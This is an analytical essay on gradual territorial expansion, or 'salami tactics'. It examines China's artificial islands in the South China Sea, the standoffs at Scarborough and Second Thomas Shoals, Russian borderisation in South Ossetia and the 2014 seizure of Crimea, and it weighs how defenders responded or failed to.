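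In July 2016 an international tribunal ruled on a case the Philippines had brought in 2013, before the dredging began. It found no legal basis for China's claim to most of the South China Sea, and it classified the seven reefs as the table shows. China rejected the award and kept the islands. In 2018 American news outlets, citing US intelligence, reported anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on Fiery Cross, Subi and Mischief. Admiral John Aquilino, the American commander in the region, said in 2022 that China had fully militarized at least three of the islands it had built.

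### Could anyone have stopped it?

The best chance was probably the summer of 2014, when China had built on four small reefs and the three large bases did not yet exist.

Ignorance explains some of the earlier inaction, since the Philippines noticed the work late and at first saw only part of it, but it does not explain the inaction in the summer of 2014. That June, Chinese experts were saying that their government planned a large island at Fiery Cross, with an airstrip and a port, and was studying the results at Johnson South. Philippine officials reportedly concluded that Fiery Cross or Subi would be next. In the terms of Maass's model, they could see that x, the losses still to come, was large, but they had no acceptable response with a reasonable chance of working.

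Governments considered several:

- **A freeze on all building.** This was the cheapest option, but it needed the consent of China, which was building fastest, and Vietnam, which was building too. Wang said he could endorse a version of it if the Philippines first dropped its legal case, which would have meant giving up its main peaceful means of pressure.
- **Publicity and protest.** The Philippines hoped to damage China's reputation. Chinese officials did respond, with new explanations and an announcement that dredging would end, but they finished the three bases first.
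- **Warships near the reefs.** The United States had not sent any within 12 nautical miles of a Chinese outpost in the Spratlys since 2012, for fear of needless escalation. By the time it did, the dredging was all but over. In any case, a ship sailing past an island shows that the sea is open and does nothing about the island.
- **Physical interference.** A Philippine presidential spokesperson ruled out military action in June 2014, and del Rosario later confirmed that there was no plan to obstruct the work. At talks in January 2015 the two allies chose joint exercises and military aid instead.

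To obstruct a dredger under naval escort, the United States would have had to start a confrontation over reefs whose ownership it took no position on. *Advancing without Attacking* describes how the Soviets in Berlin left the choice of violence to the West, and China left the same choice to its opponents in the Spratlys. *Confronting China's Maritime Expansion in the South China Sea* argues that the four Southeast Asian claimants were too weak and too divided to stop China without more American support. Vietnam has one of the stronger militaries among them, but it shares a land border with China and trades heavily with it.

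CSIS thinks that a firmer line early on might have deterred China. The report that Chinese planners had once held back to avoid controversy gives this view some support, because it suggests they considered the diplomatic consequences. But other evidence in the same study suggests that China finally carried out its plans because its position seemed to be getting worse. The Philippines had gone to court and was negotiating to give American forces access to its bases, and Vietnam was strengthening its outposts. If so, more pressure in 2014 might have made the project seem more urgent.

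Threatening something other than the reefs, such as Chinese companies' access to American exports, would have been less dangerous than a blockade and harder to ignore than a protest. In 2020 the United States restricted exports to several Chinese companies that had helped build the islands, long after the work was finished. Nobody knows whether the same restrictions would have made a difference in June 2014. After January 2015 they would have had to put much more pressure on China, because it would have been asked to abandon work in progress at all three large bases and, later, to give up finished ones.

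China's steps also grew larger. Its largest single addition before August 2014 was about 60 acres, and the next was more than ten times that size. A challenger that has tested the response has no reason to keep its steps the same size, as they were in the earlier ten-step example. By the time China began work on Mischief Reef, the American and Philippine governments had spent months responding to the dredging only with protests and proposals.

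### China's case, and the other claimants' record

Chinese officials argued throughout that the reefs were Chinese territory and that others had built first. The second claim is largely true. The Philippines, Malaysia, Vietnam and Taiwan all had airstrips in the Spratlys before China did. Malaysia had reclaimed about 70 acres, mostly in the 1980s, and the Philippines 14. Vietnam had been adding artillery, helipads and new land for years, and the US Defense Department described it as the most active claimant before China's campaign. In 2013 China held less land in the Spratlys than any other claimant except Brunei, which has no outposts.

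CSIS concedes that China's building was mostly no more illegal than anyone else's, with exceptions for damage to the marine environment and for Mischief Reef. Mischief Reef is a low-tide elevation, which a state cannot own as territory, and it lies in a zone where the Philippines has the rights to the seabed. The argument about "our own yard" therefore fails at this reef, the largest of the seven bases, whoever owns the real islands nearby.

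China's island-building was also too large to describe as "catching up." Within months, China had reclaimed more land than all the other claimants combined, and it kept building. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a CSIS project, measures construction from satellite pictures. In May 2016, its *Vietnam's Island Building* found that Vietnam had reclaimed just over 120 acres, most of it in the previous two years, compared with almost 3,000 acres for China. Vietnam had also avoided large-scale dredging of the reefs themselves.

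Still, the earlier building made a common response much harder to organise. ASEAN could not easily condemn reclamation while Vietnam was doing it, and a rule that covered only large projects would have looked aimed at China. A defender that has taken small steps itself has trouble explaining why the other side's steps are different.

### Was it a new campaign?

Many accounts trace China's behaviour to Xi, who became its leader in late 2012. Andrew Chubb (2021), in *PRC Assertiveness in the South China Sea*, tested this with a dataset covering 1970 to 2015. He defines assertiveness as statements and behaviour that strengthen a state's position in a dispute, and he sorts it into four levels:

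- declarative acts, such as laws and diplomatic notes;
- demonstrative acts, such as patrols, surveys and construction, which show control without confronting anyone;
- coercive acts, which threaten or impose punishment;
- the use of force, which includes seizing the disputed place.

The data contain 132 cases in which China did something in a new way, more often or over a wider area than in the year before. Counting news reports would have exaggerated the recent rise, because the world paid little attention to these reefs in the 1970s and 1980s. Chubb therefore drew on Chinese yearbooks and on chronologies written for officials. These sources describe China as the victim of other countries' encroachments, so he thinks any Chinese advance they record was probably deliberate.

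The accepted manuscript of *Measuring state behavior in maritime and territorial disputes* reports that China advanced its position in some way in all but four years since 1970, the last of which was 1990. Its activity surged in 1973–75, 1987–89 and 1992–95, and a much longer surge began in 2007. China took about 1.8 new or stronger actions a year outside the surges, 5.1 a year from 2007, and 5.3 a year from 2013 to 2015, when it was building the islands.

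The main change after 2007 was an increase in coercion, such as interfering with other countries' ships and surveys. Chubb finds 13 new or intensified coercive acts in the 37 years up to 2006 and 19 in the following nine. When coercive acts are excluded, the difference between the two periods is no longer statistically significant. He traces the shift to decisions in the 1990s to build up maritime law enforcement, which took about a decade to have a visible effect.

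This is good evidence against the idea that Xi began the advance. It is weaker evidence that the island-building was unexceptional, because the data count changes in behaviour without measuring their size. A new weather station and a 1,379-acre base can each add one case. The typology can also understate the importance of the construction. Chubb codes the occupation of Mischief Reef in 1994 as a use of force, even though China could present the people there as fishermen, while construction on the same reef twenty years later falls two levels lower. The levels measure how directly an act confronts a rival, and the construction confronted nobody, but it probably changed the military balance in the area more than the original seizure did.

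Chubb also shows how one step prepares the next. More than a third of the cases in his data were still in effect when the series ended. Reefs that China took in 1988 and 1994 became the foundations of its bases, and patrols that began in 2007 put two Chinese ships close enough to intervene at Scarborough Shoal in 2012. This pattern doesn't require a master plan. The Chinese government may have reacted to particular events each time, as CSIS suggests it did in 2013, and what it had already built may have allowed it to react so strongly.

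In a shorter article, *China’s assertive maritime policy is older than Xi*, Chubb argues that outsiders are unlikely to change the general direction of Chinese policy. He therefore advises against risky displays of resolve meant to make China give up its advance, and recommends countering particular moves with coordinated diplomacy, help for the region's coastguards and continued patrols. But coastguards and patrols are of limited use against a dredger working beside its own country's outpost.

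### Vietnam's islands and Antelope Reef

Since 2021 Vietnam has followed China's example by building islands in the Spratlys. AMTI's *Hanoi in High Gear* recorded 342 acres of new land in 2022, 404 in the first eleven months of 2023 and 692 in roughly the next six months. By August 2025, according to AMTI's *No Islet Left Behind*, all 21 rocks and low-tide elevations that Vietnam occupies had some artificial land. Four years earlier, 11 of them had only isolated concrete pillboxes.

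Pollock and Symon (2026), in *Could Vietnam’s new South China Sea bases open a ‘Pandora’s box’*, describe harbours and airstrips under construction and write that the scale of Vietnam's work is fast surpassing China's in the Spratlys. Vietnam's total was still smaller in May 2026, when AMTI counted about 2,771 acres, as Bloomberg reported in The Star's *Vietnam expands South China Sea outposts as Beijing attempts to reinforce competing* (2026). AMTI's *Scaling Up* had put China's total in the Spratlys at more than 3,500 acres a year earlier.

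China is far stronger than Vietnam and claims every one of these reefs, yet Vietnam has built on all of them, so the weakness of China's neighbours can't fully explain why nobody stopped China's dredgers. Whoever occupies a reef seems to have a large advantage, because the other side would have to attack an outpost to stop an expansion of a few acres at a time.

China's newest project is in the Paracel Islands, further north, which it has controlled since driving out South Vietnamese forces in 1974. Vietnam and Taiwan also claim them. Large-scale dredging began at Antelope Reef in late 2025. By July 2026, it was China's biggest outpost in the Paracels, according to Zhou (2026) in *Is China’s island-building push at Antelope Reef nearing the finish line?* Satellite pictures from September show what appears to be a runway nearly three kilometres long, The Straits Times reported in *China bolsters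 South China Sea push with new island runway*. Analysts expect the runway to be in use by mid-2027, though they disagree about how much difference it will make.

The Chinese foreign ministry has called this "necessary construction" to improve living and working conditions on the islands, much as it did in 2014. Vietnam calls it completely illegal, and other governments in the region have said little. China's old assurances are now less trusted, however. In 2026 a small floating structure appeared at Scarborough Shoal, and China described it as a research platform. The Philippine defence secretary, Gilbert Teodoro, recalled Xi's words at the White House and said, "If they … lied before, they can lie now," according to Lendon, Zhuang and Chang in *‘Salami slicing’*.

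In August 2026 Reuters reviewed satellite images showing a new three-pronged structure on Yagong, another islet in the Paracels, near Antelope Reef. Security analysts said it was too early to be sure what the structure was for (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *New installations emerge on islet as China accelerates South China Sea build-up*, 2026).

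## Scarborough Shoal and Second Thomas Shoal, where the outcomes differed

China took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012 without firing a shot. It has never taken Second Thomas Shoal, where a few Philippine marines live on a ship that their navy ran aground in 1999. Both reefs lie inside the exclusive economic zone of the Philippines, which is a treaty ally of the United States. Two cases can't prove much about what makes salami tactics work, but both involve the same three countries, which narrows the possible explanations for the different outcomes.

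### How the Philippines lost Scarborough

Scarborough Shoal is a ring of coral about 140 miles west of Luzon, the main Philippine island. Its lagoon is good for fishing and shelters small boats from typhoons. China, Taiwan and the Philippines all claim it. Until 2012 the Philippines controlled it in practice, and its navy often detained Chinese fishermen or sent them away.

AMTI summarises the standoff, drawing on a CSIS case study. On 10 April 2012 armed sailors from the largest Philippine warship boarded Chinese fishing boats in the lagoon. They were preparing to make arrests when two unarmed Chinese surveillance ships took up position outside the lagoon's narrow entrance. The Philippines could no longer take the fishermen away without pushing past these ships. Two days later it replaced the warship with a coast guard vessel to reduce tensions.

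On 13 April the fishing boats left, and each government had only one ship remaining at the shoal. The standoff might have ended there, but the Philippines objected to the fishermen keeping their catch and refused to withdraw its last ship first. Ten days later Chinese state media announced that two Chinese ships had left as a gesture. The Philippines, perhaps out of confusion, sent a second vessel into the lagoon. By 21 May it had two vessels there against five Chinese government ships and more than a dozen trawlers.

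Philippine leaders had hoped for more American help. At a meeting in Washington on 30 April, American officials reaffirmed the alliance but did not say whether the mutual defence treaty applied in the South China Sea. On 15 June the Philippines withdrew both vessels, at first citing a typhoon. Days later it complained that China had not kept an agreement to leave too.

Accounts still differ on what China had agreed to. In the usual account, the American diplomat Kurt Campbell negotiated an immediate mutual withdrawal with Fu Ying, China's vice foreign minister, and China broke the agreement. In the rival account, Fu promised only to pass the suggestion on to her superiors. Antonio Trillanes, a Philippine senator who had been arranging through a separate back channel for China to quietly remove two ships a day, said China had never committed to a total pullout. The Chinese scholar Wang (2012)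 describes an agreement of 5 June to withdraw government vessels from the lagoon, which would not have required them to leave the area. China Economic Review's *Chinese vessels withdraw from disputed area of the South China Sea* reports that the Philippine foreign secretary said all the Chinese ships had gone, though if they had, they later came back.

Fu (2023), in *Huangyan Dao* (the Chinese name for the shoal), blames the Philippines for the whole affair. She says its sailors held fishermen at gunpoint and its diplomats refused to talk, and she argues that treaties signed between 1898 and 1930 put the shoal outside Philippine territory. Her claim that the diplomats refused to talk is hard to reconcile with the negotiations of 13 April, but she has a point about who began the crisis. Wong (2024), in *The 2012 Scarborough Shoal Standoff*, also concludes that the Philippines instigated it,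 and that China escalated with "reactive assertiveness".

Whatever the terms were, the Philippines decided not to send its ships back. By July, Chinese ships were reportedly chasing Filipino fishermen away. China had gained the shoal by staying after the Philippine ships left, and the Philippines could recover it only by forcing the Chinese ships out.

### The 2016 warning and what it left open

China could then have built an island at Scarborough Shoal, as it was doing in the Spratlys. In March 2016 the head of the US Navy said Chinese ships appeared to be surveying the shoal. The Financial Times later reported that President Barack Obama had warned Xi Jinping that month of serious consequences if China reclaimed land there. American attack aircraft flew near the shoal in April.

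China has not built on Scarborough Shoal. In July 2026, *Occupational Risk?* (Sato 2026) still described permanent construction and land reclamation there as red lines that China had not crossed. The warning had a better chance of succeeding than American protests in the Spratlys because China had not yet started building. But nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much it mattered. Rodrigo Duterte became president of the Philippines in June 2016 and sought better relations with China, which gave Xi another reason to hold off.

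The warning was about building, and China has since strengthened its control in other ways. In September 2025 it approved a national nature reserve at the shoal, which gives its coast guard an environmental reason to keep fishermen out. It installed two buoys in October. On 25 May 2026 the Philippines found the floating platform, six metres square, that China described as a research facility inside the lagoon. The Philippines protested in June. The platform was gone by 17 June, and China had lost very little by using it as a probe.

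Sato also counts ship-days, each meaning one ship present for one day. The Chinese coast guard had 516 at Scarborough in 2024, 1,099 in 2025 and 933 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure averages 156 a month, compared with 43 for Philippine government vessels. Chinese ships now patrol a perimeter about 30 nautical miles from the shoal, with militia boats closer in.

The Philippine Coast Guard said a Chinese coast guard ship fired a water cannon at a Philippine fisheries vessel on 23 July 2026 and hit it indirectly (AsiaOne, *China fires water cannon on Philippine ship at Scarborough Shoal, Manila says*, 2026). The Philippines reported another water-cannon attack the next day, during an attempt to resupply fishermen. Chinese officials regard Scarborough Shoal as Chinese territory and call their coast guard's operations there law enforcement.

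Announcing a patrol may sometimes matter more than carrying it out. China's military said that it had conducted a combat-readiness patrol around Scarborough Shoal on 29 November. Daily Tribune's *AFP calls out China over alleged Scarborough Shoal patrols* (2026) reports that the Philippine armed forces replied that they had watched Chinese ships there all day and seen no such patrol. Whichever account is true, China can later cite the announcement as evidence that it administers the shoal.

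### Policing and mapping the sea east of Taiwan

In June 2026 three ships from China's civilian maritime safety agency sailed between the Philippines and Taiwan and began patrolling the waters east of Taiwan. Lendon and colleagues report that observers had never seen the agency's ships there. China said the ships had mapped the seabed in the area for the first time. Taiwan's coast guard said the Chinese ships had radioed challenges to merchant ships heading for the island.

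A state can't occupy open sea as it occupies a reef, but it can start acting there as governments do in their own waters. If enough captains answer China's radio calls, China can say that captains already accept its authority, as East Germany could have said of drivers who showed their papers. Ray Powell, who runs a Stanford project on China's gray-zone activity, thinks China could next stop ships or send them to Chinese ports before they continue. He mentions gas carriers, since Taiwan imports almost all its energy.

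That is a forecast, and one patrol changes little unless the ships keep coming back. But the survey is useful immediately, because better charts help submarines and show where undersea cables lie.

A social media account run by China's state broadcaster said the mapping was an answer to foreign claims that China could not exert authority in these waters, which it described as future "nearshore waters" under Chinese jurisdiction. Chinese officials had condemned talks between Japan and the Philippines about their overlapping zones in the area, and analysts think those talks may have prompted the mission. Britain, France and Germany issued a joint statement of concern, and they seem to have had few other options for responding to a survey ship.

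### A rusting ship that needs groceries

When the BRP Sierra Madre, an American-built landing ship from the 1940s, ran aground on Second Thomas Shoal, the Philippines blamed a malfunction. According to AMTI, Chinese officials have complained repeatedly that President Joseph Estrada promised to tow the ship away. The Philippines did not admit until March 2014 that it had put the ship there deliberately, as a permanent post. It had taken the shoal with a fait accompli and a cover story, much as China had done at nearby Mischief Reef.

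The marines need food and water, and the hull needs repairs. If China lets everything through, the Philippines can rebuild the ship and stay indefinitely. If it blocks everything, the marines will eventually have to leave without China having to attack them. Chinese officials have therefore said they object to building materials but not to food. Each supply trip tests whether China will stop the boat and whether the Philippines will turn back.

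In March 2014 Chinese cutters turned back two supply ships with sirens and megaphones. China said the ships carried construction materials, and some other sources suggested this was partly true. The Philippines airdropped supplies, but not enough to sustain the marines for long. At the end of the month it sent another boat, with journalists aboard. A Chinese cutter passed 70 yards in front of it and ordered it to leave. After an hour the boat escaped into shallow water, where the larger cutter could not safely follow.

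In the most violent encounter, on 17 June 2024, Chinese coast guard personnel carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats near the Sierra Madre and seized equipment, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. Chinese officials said the Philippine boats had intruded and approached Chinese vessels dangerously, and that their own coast guard had acted with restraint.

The two governments reached a provisional understanding on supply trips a month later. USIP's *China, Philippines Have Big Disagreements Over Their Recent Deal* noted at once that the two sides understood it in fundamentally different ways. China says the Philippines must report each trip in advance and get permission, but the Philippines says it needs no permission. The understanding worked for about two years anyway, probably because each government could describe the same trip differently to its own public.

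### Supplies by permission, 2026

That became harder to sustain in 2026. The Philippines said that on 20 July Chinese personnel hit a navy sailor on the head with a wooden baton near the shoal. Chinese state media published a picture of injured Filipinos being transferred the next day and said the Chinese coast guard had supervised and assisted.

On 24 September Chinese ships met a Philippine supply mission about 60 nautical miles from the shoal, and the Philippine commander called the mission off. A Philippine Coast Guard spokesman said that a Chinese warship had warned of "compulsory measures" and that a Chinese vessel had then threatened a collision, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Standoff Between China and Philippines Near Second Thomas Shoal*. But a spokesman for the Philippine armed forces said that one couldn't quite call it a block, because the Chinese ships had followed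 the convoy, told it to leave and kept coming closer, according to Daily Tribune's *Chinese vessels interfere with Philippine resupply mission to Ayungin Shoal* (2026), which uses the Philippine name for the shoal. *China Coast Guard thwarts Philippine illegal resupply attempt around Ren'ai Jiao* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that China had refused the request beforehand and that the supply ship withdrew after verbal warnings.

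Two weeks later a sick sailor needed to leave the Sierra Madre. Daily Tribune's *China Coast Guard disrupts medical evacuation at Ayungin Shoal* (2026) gives the Philippine timetable for 8 October:

- At about 7:30 a.m. a Chinese ship turned on its water cannon as the Philippine vessel *Cabra* came within nine nautical miles. The water did not hit the *Cabra*, which moved away and waited.
- The Philippine Coast Guard proposed a meeting point 2.5 nautical miles from the Sierra Madre. The Chinese crew refused and at 12:52 p.m. insisted on one farther out.
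- The *Cabra* sent a small boat at 1:46 p.m., with a Chinese boat following it, and took on the patient at about 3:15.

The Philippines says that this delayed the evacuation by nearly ten hours. *Exclusive video shows Philippine medical evacuation near Ren’ai Jiao* (Feng, 2026) gives the Chinese version, in which the *Cabra* entered without permission and the Chinese coast guard then allowed the transfer on humanitarian grounds, at a place it had chosen. The two accounts agree on most of the events, including that the patient got off the ship and that China chose where the transfer took place.

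A supply trip went through on 21 October. Xinhua's *China Coast Guard monitors latest Philippine resupply activity at Ren'ai Jiao* (2026) said China had approved it, but the Philippine armed forces denied needing approval. Fan and Shen's *Philippines denies needing China's approval for resupply* (2026) then described a video in which the Philippine crew answered Chinese questions down to the weight of each item. Their newspaper is partisan, but if its account of the video is accurate, China obtained a recorded inspection of the supplies delivered to the marines.

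President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. says in Daily Tribune's *Filipino troops defy Chinese order to leave Kota Island* (2026) that trips like the evacuation used to cause no trouble, but "now, there are more stated requirements for permission". China can therefore strengthen its position at Second Thomas without touching the Sierra Madre. By December 2026 the Philippines still held the reef but had less control over the route to it.

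### Why the Philippines kept only one of them

At Scarborough the Philippines relied on ships that could leave because of a typhoon or a negotiated withdrawal, while the Sierra Madre is grounded at Second Thomas Shoal and can't leave. Fu writes in her memoir that in November 1999 a second Philippine navy ship ran aground, this time beside the entrance to Scarborough's lagoon, and its crew reported a flooded engine room. China did not believe this. Its premier, Zhu Rongji, was due at a summit in Manila and waited in Malaysia until the Philippines promised to tow the ship off. If that ship had stayed, China would have had to deal with a crew on the reef in 2012.

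The grounded ship also determines who must use force first. China would have to board it or drag it off the reef with marines on board, whereas at Scarborough the Philippines would have to push Chinese ships out of the way. Research on tripwires gives good reason to doubt that the marines' deaths would automatically bring in the United States, but China would still have to use force first. This protection weakens with distance from the ship. Sixty miles out, Chinese ships can block a Philippine vessel, and its captain must decide whether to risk a collision.

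The American treaty with the Philippines explains less of the difference than one might expect. It covers armed attacks on either country's armed forces, public vessels or aircraft in the Pacific. The United States did not say plainly until 2019 that this included the South China Sea, and guidelines issued in 2023 added coast guard vessels. By 2019 the Philippines had already held Second Thomas for twenty years under the vaguer wording, and it has not regained Scarborough since the wording became clearer. Fu regards Scarborough as Chinese territory and therefore argues that the treaty never covered it.

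The treaty probably does limit how far China goes. China has used water cannon, batons and, in June 2024, even axes, but neither ally has been willing to call this an armed attack. A few weeks before the June clash, Marcos said that a Chinese act that deliberately killed a Filipino would come very close to an act of war. His statement warns China against killing anyone, but it also suggests that lesser injuries will not bring in the United States. Eisenhower and Dulles had the same difficulty over Quemoy.

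The outcomes may have differed because China wants Scarborough more than Second Thomas. Scarborough has a large lagoon and lies close to Luzon, and China has no other base in that part of the sea, whereas it already has one at Mischief Reef, beside Second Thomas. But AMTI reports that in January 2014 China offered to withdraw from Scarborough if the Philippines suspended its case before the international tribunal. If the offer was sincere, China did not consider Scarborough too valuable to trade. The Philippine cabinet did not find the offer credible and rejected it.

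The ship's immobility and the need to use force first seem to me the better explanation for the different outcomes. We can't tell from the two reefs which factor matters more, because the ship provides both.

### Does publicizing the incidents help?

Under Marcos, the Philippines has replaced quiet diplomacy with what it calls transparency. Its coast guard films encounters with Chinese ships and releases the footage, often within a day.

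The best evidence that publicity works comes from the supply trip of March 2014. AMTI concludes that the journalists aboard increased the damage to China's reputation and seemed to help the Philippines, though it adds that embarrassing China could easily have backfired. Footage also makes it harder to pass off a deliberate act as an accident, and it gives allies something to show their own voters. China appears to care who is watching. In the waters they monitor, the Philippine armed forces counted 19 Chinese vessels during the week of the November 2026 ASEAN summit in Manila and 48 the week after, according to Daily Tribune's *Chinese vessels in WPS surge to 48 after ASEAN Summit* (2026). Two weeks of counts are weak evidence, as the spokesman who gave them acknowledged.

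Misalucha-Willoughby (2026), in *Op-Ed*, argues that publicity has won support at home without changing what China does. She cites the September and October incidents and a rise in Chinese warships and coast guard vessels around four reefs and islands, from 56 in August to 101 in September. She wants the Philippines to add firmer arrangements with its allies and clearer red lines. SunStar's *66 ships detected in 4 key WPS features in November* (2026) reports that the count then fell to 80 in October and 66 in November. The Philippines was publicizing incidents throughout, so neither the rise nor the fall is strong evidence about the policy's effect, and no one knows what China would have done without the publicity.

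Publicity can also make it harder for China to back down. Some of AMTI's sources think Chinese officials abandoned the 2012 withdrawal because the Philippines had announced it and they did not want to look weak at home. By contrast, neither government released the text of the 2024 understanding at the time. *Philippines accuses China of obstructing resupply mission in South China Sea* (Corrales, 2026) reports that the Philippine foreign ministry has credited the understanding with helping to prevent confrontations. China has since begun releasing its own videos, and each one that shows a Filipino crew answering questions makes it harder for the Philippines to accept the next inspection quietly.

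## Russia in Georgia and Ukraine, and at NATO's borders

Russia has fenced off land in Georgia in even smaller steps than those at Scarborough and Second Thomas Shoal, some no bigger than an orchard. It also took the whole Crimean peninsula from Ukraine in under a month in 2014, and in 2022 it sent an army to take Kyiv. The theory explains the Georgian fences well and Crimea fairly well, but it is much harder to apply to the 2022 invasion.

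### The moving boundary in Georgia

South Ossetia, a small region in northern Georgia, broke away in the early 1990s. In August 2008, after separatist attacks, Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, ordered an assault on it. Russia sent in its army, won in five days, and recognised South Ossetia and another breakaway region, Abkhazia, as independent states. Few other governments have recognised them. The European Union calls the edge of South Ossetia an administrative boundary line, because in Soviet times it was only an internal division of Georgia. The EU's Monitoring Mission has patrolled the line since the war, but only from the Georgian side, as it has no access to South Ossetia.

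In November 2010 a patrol from the EU Monitoring Mission (EUMM) saw seven armed Russians and South Ossetians escorting three civilians who were measuring the ground near the village of Ditsi (EUMM 2010). Russian soldiers began putting up barbed wire in early 2013 and took over land that Georgia had been administering, according to Civil.ge's *Amnesty International*. New fences appeared at Ditsi that May, and the EUMM sent a patrol there at once (EUMM 2013). The Georgian news site DFWatch reported that the wire had moved the boundary line 300 metres into Georgian-controlled territory. Civil.ge's *EUMM Reports on Resumption of ‘Borderisation’* describes a smaller step, in which 160 metres of metal poles and 35 metres of barbed wire were put up, with warning signs nearby in the middle of cultivated fields.

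On 10 July 2015, border signs appeared further south near two more villages. According to an article archived on News Sniffer, the monitors measured one sign 300 metres south of an earlier marker near Orchosani and another a kilometre further south near Tsitelubani, but would not say whether either was beyond the boundary line. Rettman (2015) put the advance at 450 metres. Civil.ge reported that the signs left 1,605 metres of the Baku–Supsa oil pipeline outside Georgian control, and one stood within sight of Georgia's main east–west highway. A Russian deputy foreign minister dismissed the complaints as far-fetched propaganda, and Russia told Georgia to discuss any claims about the border with South Ossetia, according to Turan (2015).

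The monitors had good reason to be cautious. The head of the mission explained in The New York Times' *In Russia's 'Frozen Zone,' a Creeping Border With Georgia* (2016) that nobody had ever agreed on the line and that its position depended on which map was used. Russia was using a map that the Soviet general staff had drawn in the 1980s.

Russia wants to turn the line into an international border, but whether it also uses the fences to gain more land is less certain. A government that wanted land would keep finding reasons to go past the line, while soldiers who were only marking a fixed line from an old map should stop there. Some of the fencing does follow the line, including nearly 400 metres described in Civil.ge's *EUMM on S.Ossetia ‘Borderization’*.

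The events of 2019 near the villages of Chorchana and Tsnelisi are harder to explain as map-reading. From January, EUMM monitors noticed paint marks on trees that nobody claimed responsibility for. In late August, Georgia's interior ministry set up an observation post about 240 metres inside Georgian-controlled territory. South Ossetian forces then set up new positions, signs and flags as far as 1.3 kilometres beyond the traditional line, according to EUMM's *Situation at the Administrative Boundary Line with South Ossetia* (2019). Georgia had responded to a probe early and with a limited measure, and the other side reacted by moving further forward.

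The fences badly harm people who live beside them. Amnesty International's *Behind Barbed Wire* (2018) cites a Georgian government count of 34 divided villages and estimates that 800 to 1,000 families had lost some or all access to farmland and woods. One farmer, Amiran Gugutishvili, used to harvest more than a hundred boxes of apples a year from an orchard he can now only see through the fence. But no Georgian government would go to war with Russia over an orchard, especially with an army that Russia had defeated in five days. Each loss is tiny compared with what Georgia would lose by trying to reverse it, as Maass's model requires.

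Russia may be keeping up its pressure even though the boundary is quieter. The Irish Times (2024) reported that detentions have fallen over the years partly because the fences, and fear of arrest, keep people from crossing. In *The EU’s mission contributing to stability in Georgia since 2008*, a spokesman for the monitors tells Kakalashvili (2026) that shootings are now very uncommon, but that the South Ossetian crossing points are closed or open only for the last ten days of each month. Georgian and South Ossetian representatives discussed detentions in September 2026 but agreed on little, according to DFWatch's *Georgia demands release of detainees at Ergneti talks* (2026).

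Russia now makes its larger gains in South Ossetia through treaties. On 9 May 2026 Vladimir Putin and the South Ossetian leader signed an agreement to coordinate foreign, defence and border policy. Georgia's foreign minister called it a further step towards annexation, according to OC Media's *Tbilisi says Russia advances annexation steps in Georgia* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU calls Russia’s Abkhazia, South Ossetia moves illegal* (2026) reports that by August a Russian official was South Ossetia's acting president. The EU rejected the region's presidential election of 18 September as "null and void", according to The Brussels Times' *EU rejects South Ossetia election as violation of Georgia’s sovereignty* (2026), but Russia has faced such statements throughout the eighteen years since the war.

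### Crimea, February and March 2014

Crimea is a Black Sea peninsula with about two million people, most of them Russian speakers. The Soviet government transferred it from Russia to Ukraine in 1954. Russia kept its Black Sea Fleet at Sevastopol under an agreement with Ukraine, so it already had troops there when protesters in Kyiv brought down Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych.

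| 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 February | Ukraine's parliament removes Yanukovych, who has fled Kyiv. |
| 23 February | Putin, by his own later account, ends an all-night meeting by telling his security chiefs to start work on returning Crimea to Russia. |
| 26 February | Supporters of Ukraine and of Russia hold rival demonstrations outside the Crimean parliament in Simferopol. |
| 27 February | Soldiers without insignia seize the parliament and government buildings. With armed men in the building, deputies install Sergei Aksyonov as prime minister and call a referendum on autonomy. |
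| 28 February | Armed men appear at Simferopol's airport and the Belbek military airfield. Ukraine's security council meets in Kyiv. |
| 1 March | Aksyonov asks Putin for help, and Russia's upper house authorises the use of force in Ukraine. |
| 2 March | Soldiers surround Ukrainian bases. The head of Ukraine's navy, appointed the day before, changes sides. |
| 4 March | Putin says the armed men are local self-defence groups. |
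| 6 March | Crimea's parliament votes to join Russia and moves the referendum up to 16 March. |
| 16 March | Officials report 97 per cent in favour of joining Russia. |
| 18 March | Putin signs a treaty annexing Crimea. A Ukrainian soldier dies in a shooting at a base in Simferopol. |
| 19–24 March | Russian forces storm most of the remaining bases, and Kyiv orders its troops to leave. |

Crimea was a large territory to seize, but Russia took it in small steps. Ukrainian commanders saw masked men at their gates who had not fired at them and whose government denied sending them. The Russian fleet's legal presence in Crimea made the situation more ambiguous. On 28 February, much as one might report a breach of a lease, acting president Oleksandr Turchynov complained that Russian servicemen were moving around Crimea in directions Ukraine had not agreed to, according to the Verkhovna Rada's *Oleksandr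 Turchynov* (2014).

Putin suggested that the men had bought their Russian-looking uniforms in local shops, but later admitted that Russian servicemen had backed the self-defence forces. The timing looks opportunistic. Maass argues in *Salami Tactics* that Yanukovych's fall surprised Putin, who would probably have preferred to keep a friendly president in Kyiv.

The official turnout in Crimea's referendum was 83 per cent, and the ballot had no option to keep things as they were. Maass also cites figures published by Putin's own Human Rights Council, which put the vote at 50 to 60 per cent in favour on a 30 per cent turnout, and treats them as the real result. But these figures came from a council member's conversations in Crimea, so they are weak evidence for any exact number.

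### Why Kyiv and Washington did not fight

Euromaidan Press' *Could Ukraine have fought off Crimean occupation?* (2019) reproduces a shortened transcript of the security council meeting on 28 February, which shows unusually closely how a defender decides what to do. The acting defence minister, Ihor Teniukh, said that Ukraine had 15,000 troops in Crimea, of whom at most 2,000 would obey an order to use their weapons. Russia had more than 20,000 there. Teniukh could gather about 5,000 capable troops from elsewhere in the country, but he expected to lose them if he sent them.

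He was more worried about the 38,000 Russian troops along Ukraine's eastern border. If they entered the Chernihiv region in the morning, he said, they would be in Kyiv by evening. The head of the security service reported that many officers would not obey the new government and that Russia had massive local support. The prime minister, Arseniy Yatseniuk, said the treasury was empty. During the meeting, the speaker of Russia's lower house called Turchynov to pass on threats from Putin.

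Several people in the room had learned caution from Georgia, where Saakashvili had fought in 2008 and given Russia its pretext. Yatseniuk thought that declaring martial law would let Russia say it was invading to protect Russian speakers. The former prime minister Yuliya Tymoshenko said that Putin wanted to repeat what he had done in Abkhazia and was waiting for a reason. In Maass's model, fear of further losses is a reason to resist, but in Kyiv it was a reason not to, because leaders feared that resisting in Crimea would cost them the rest of Ukraine.

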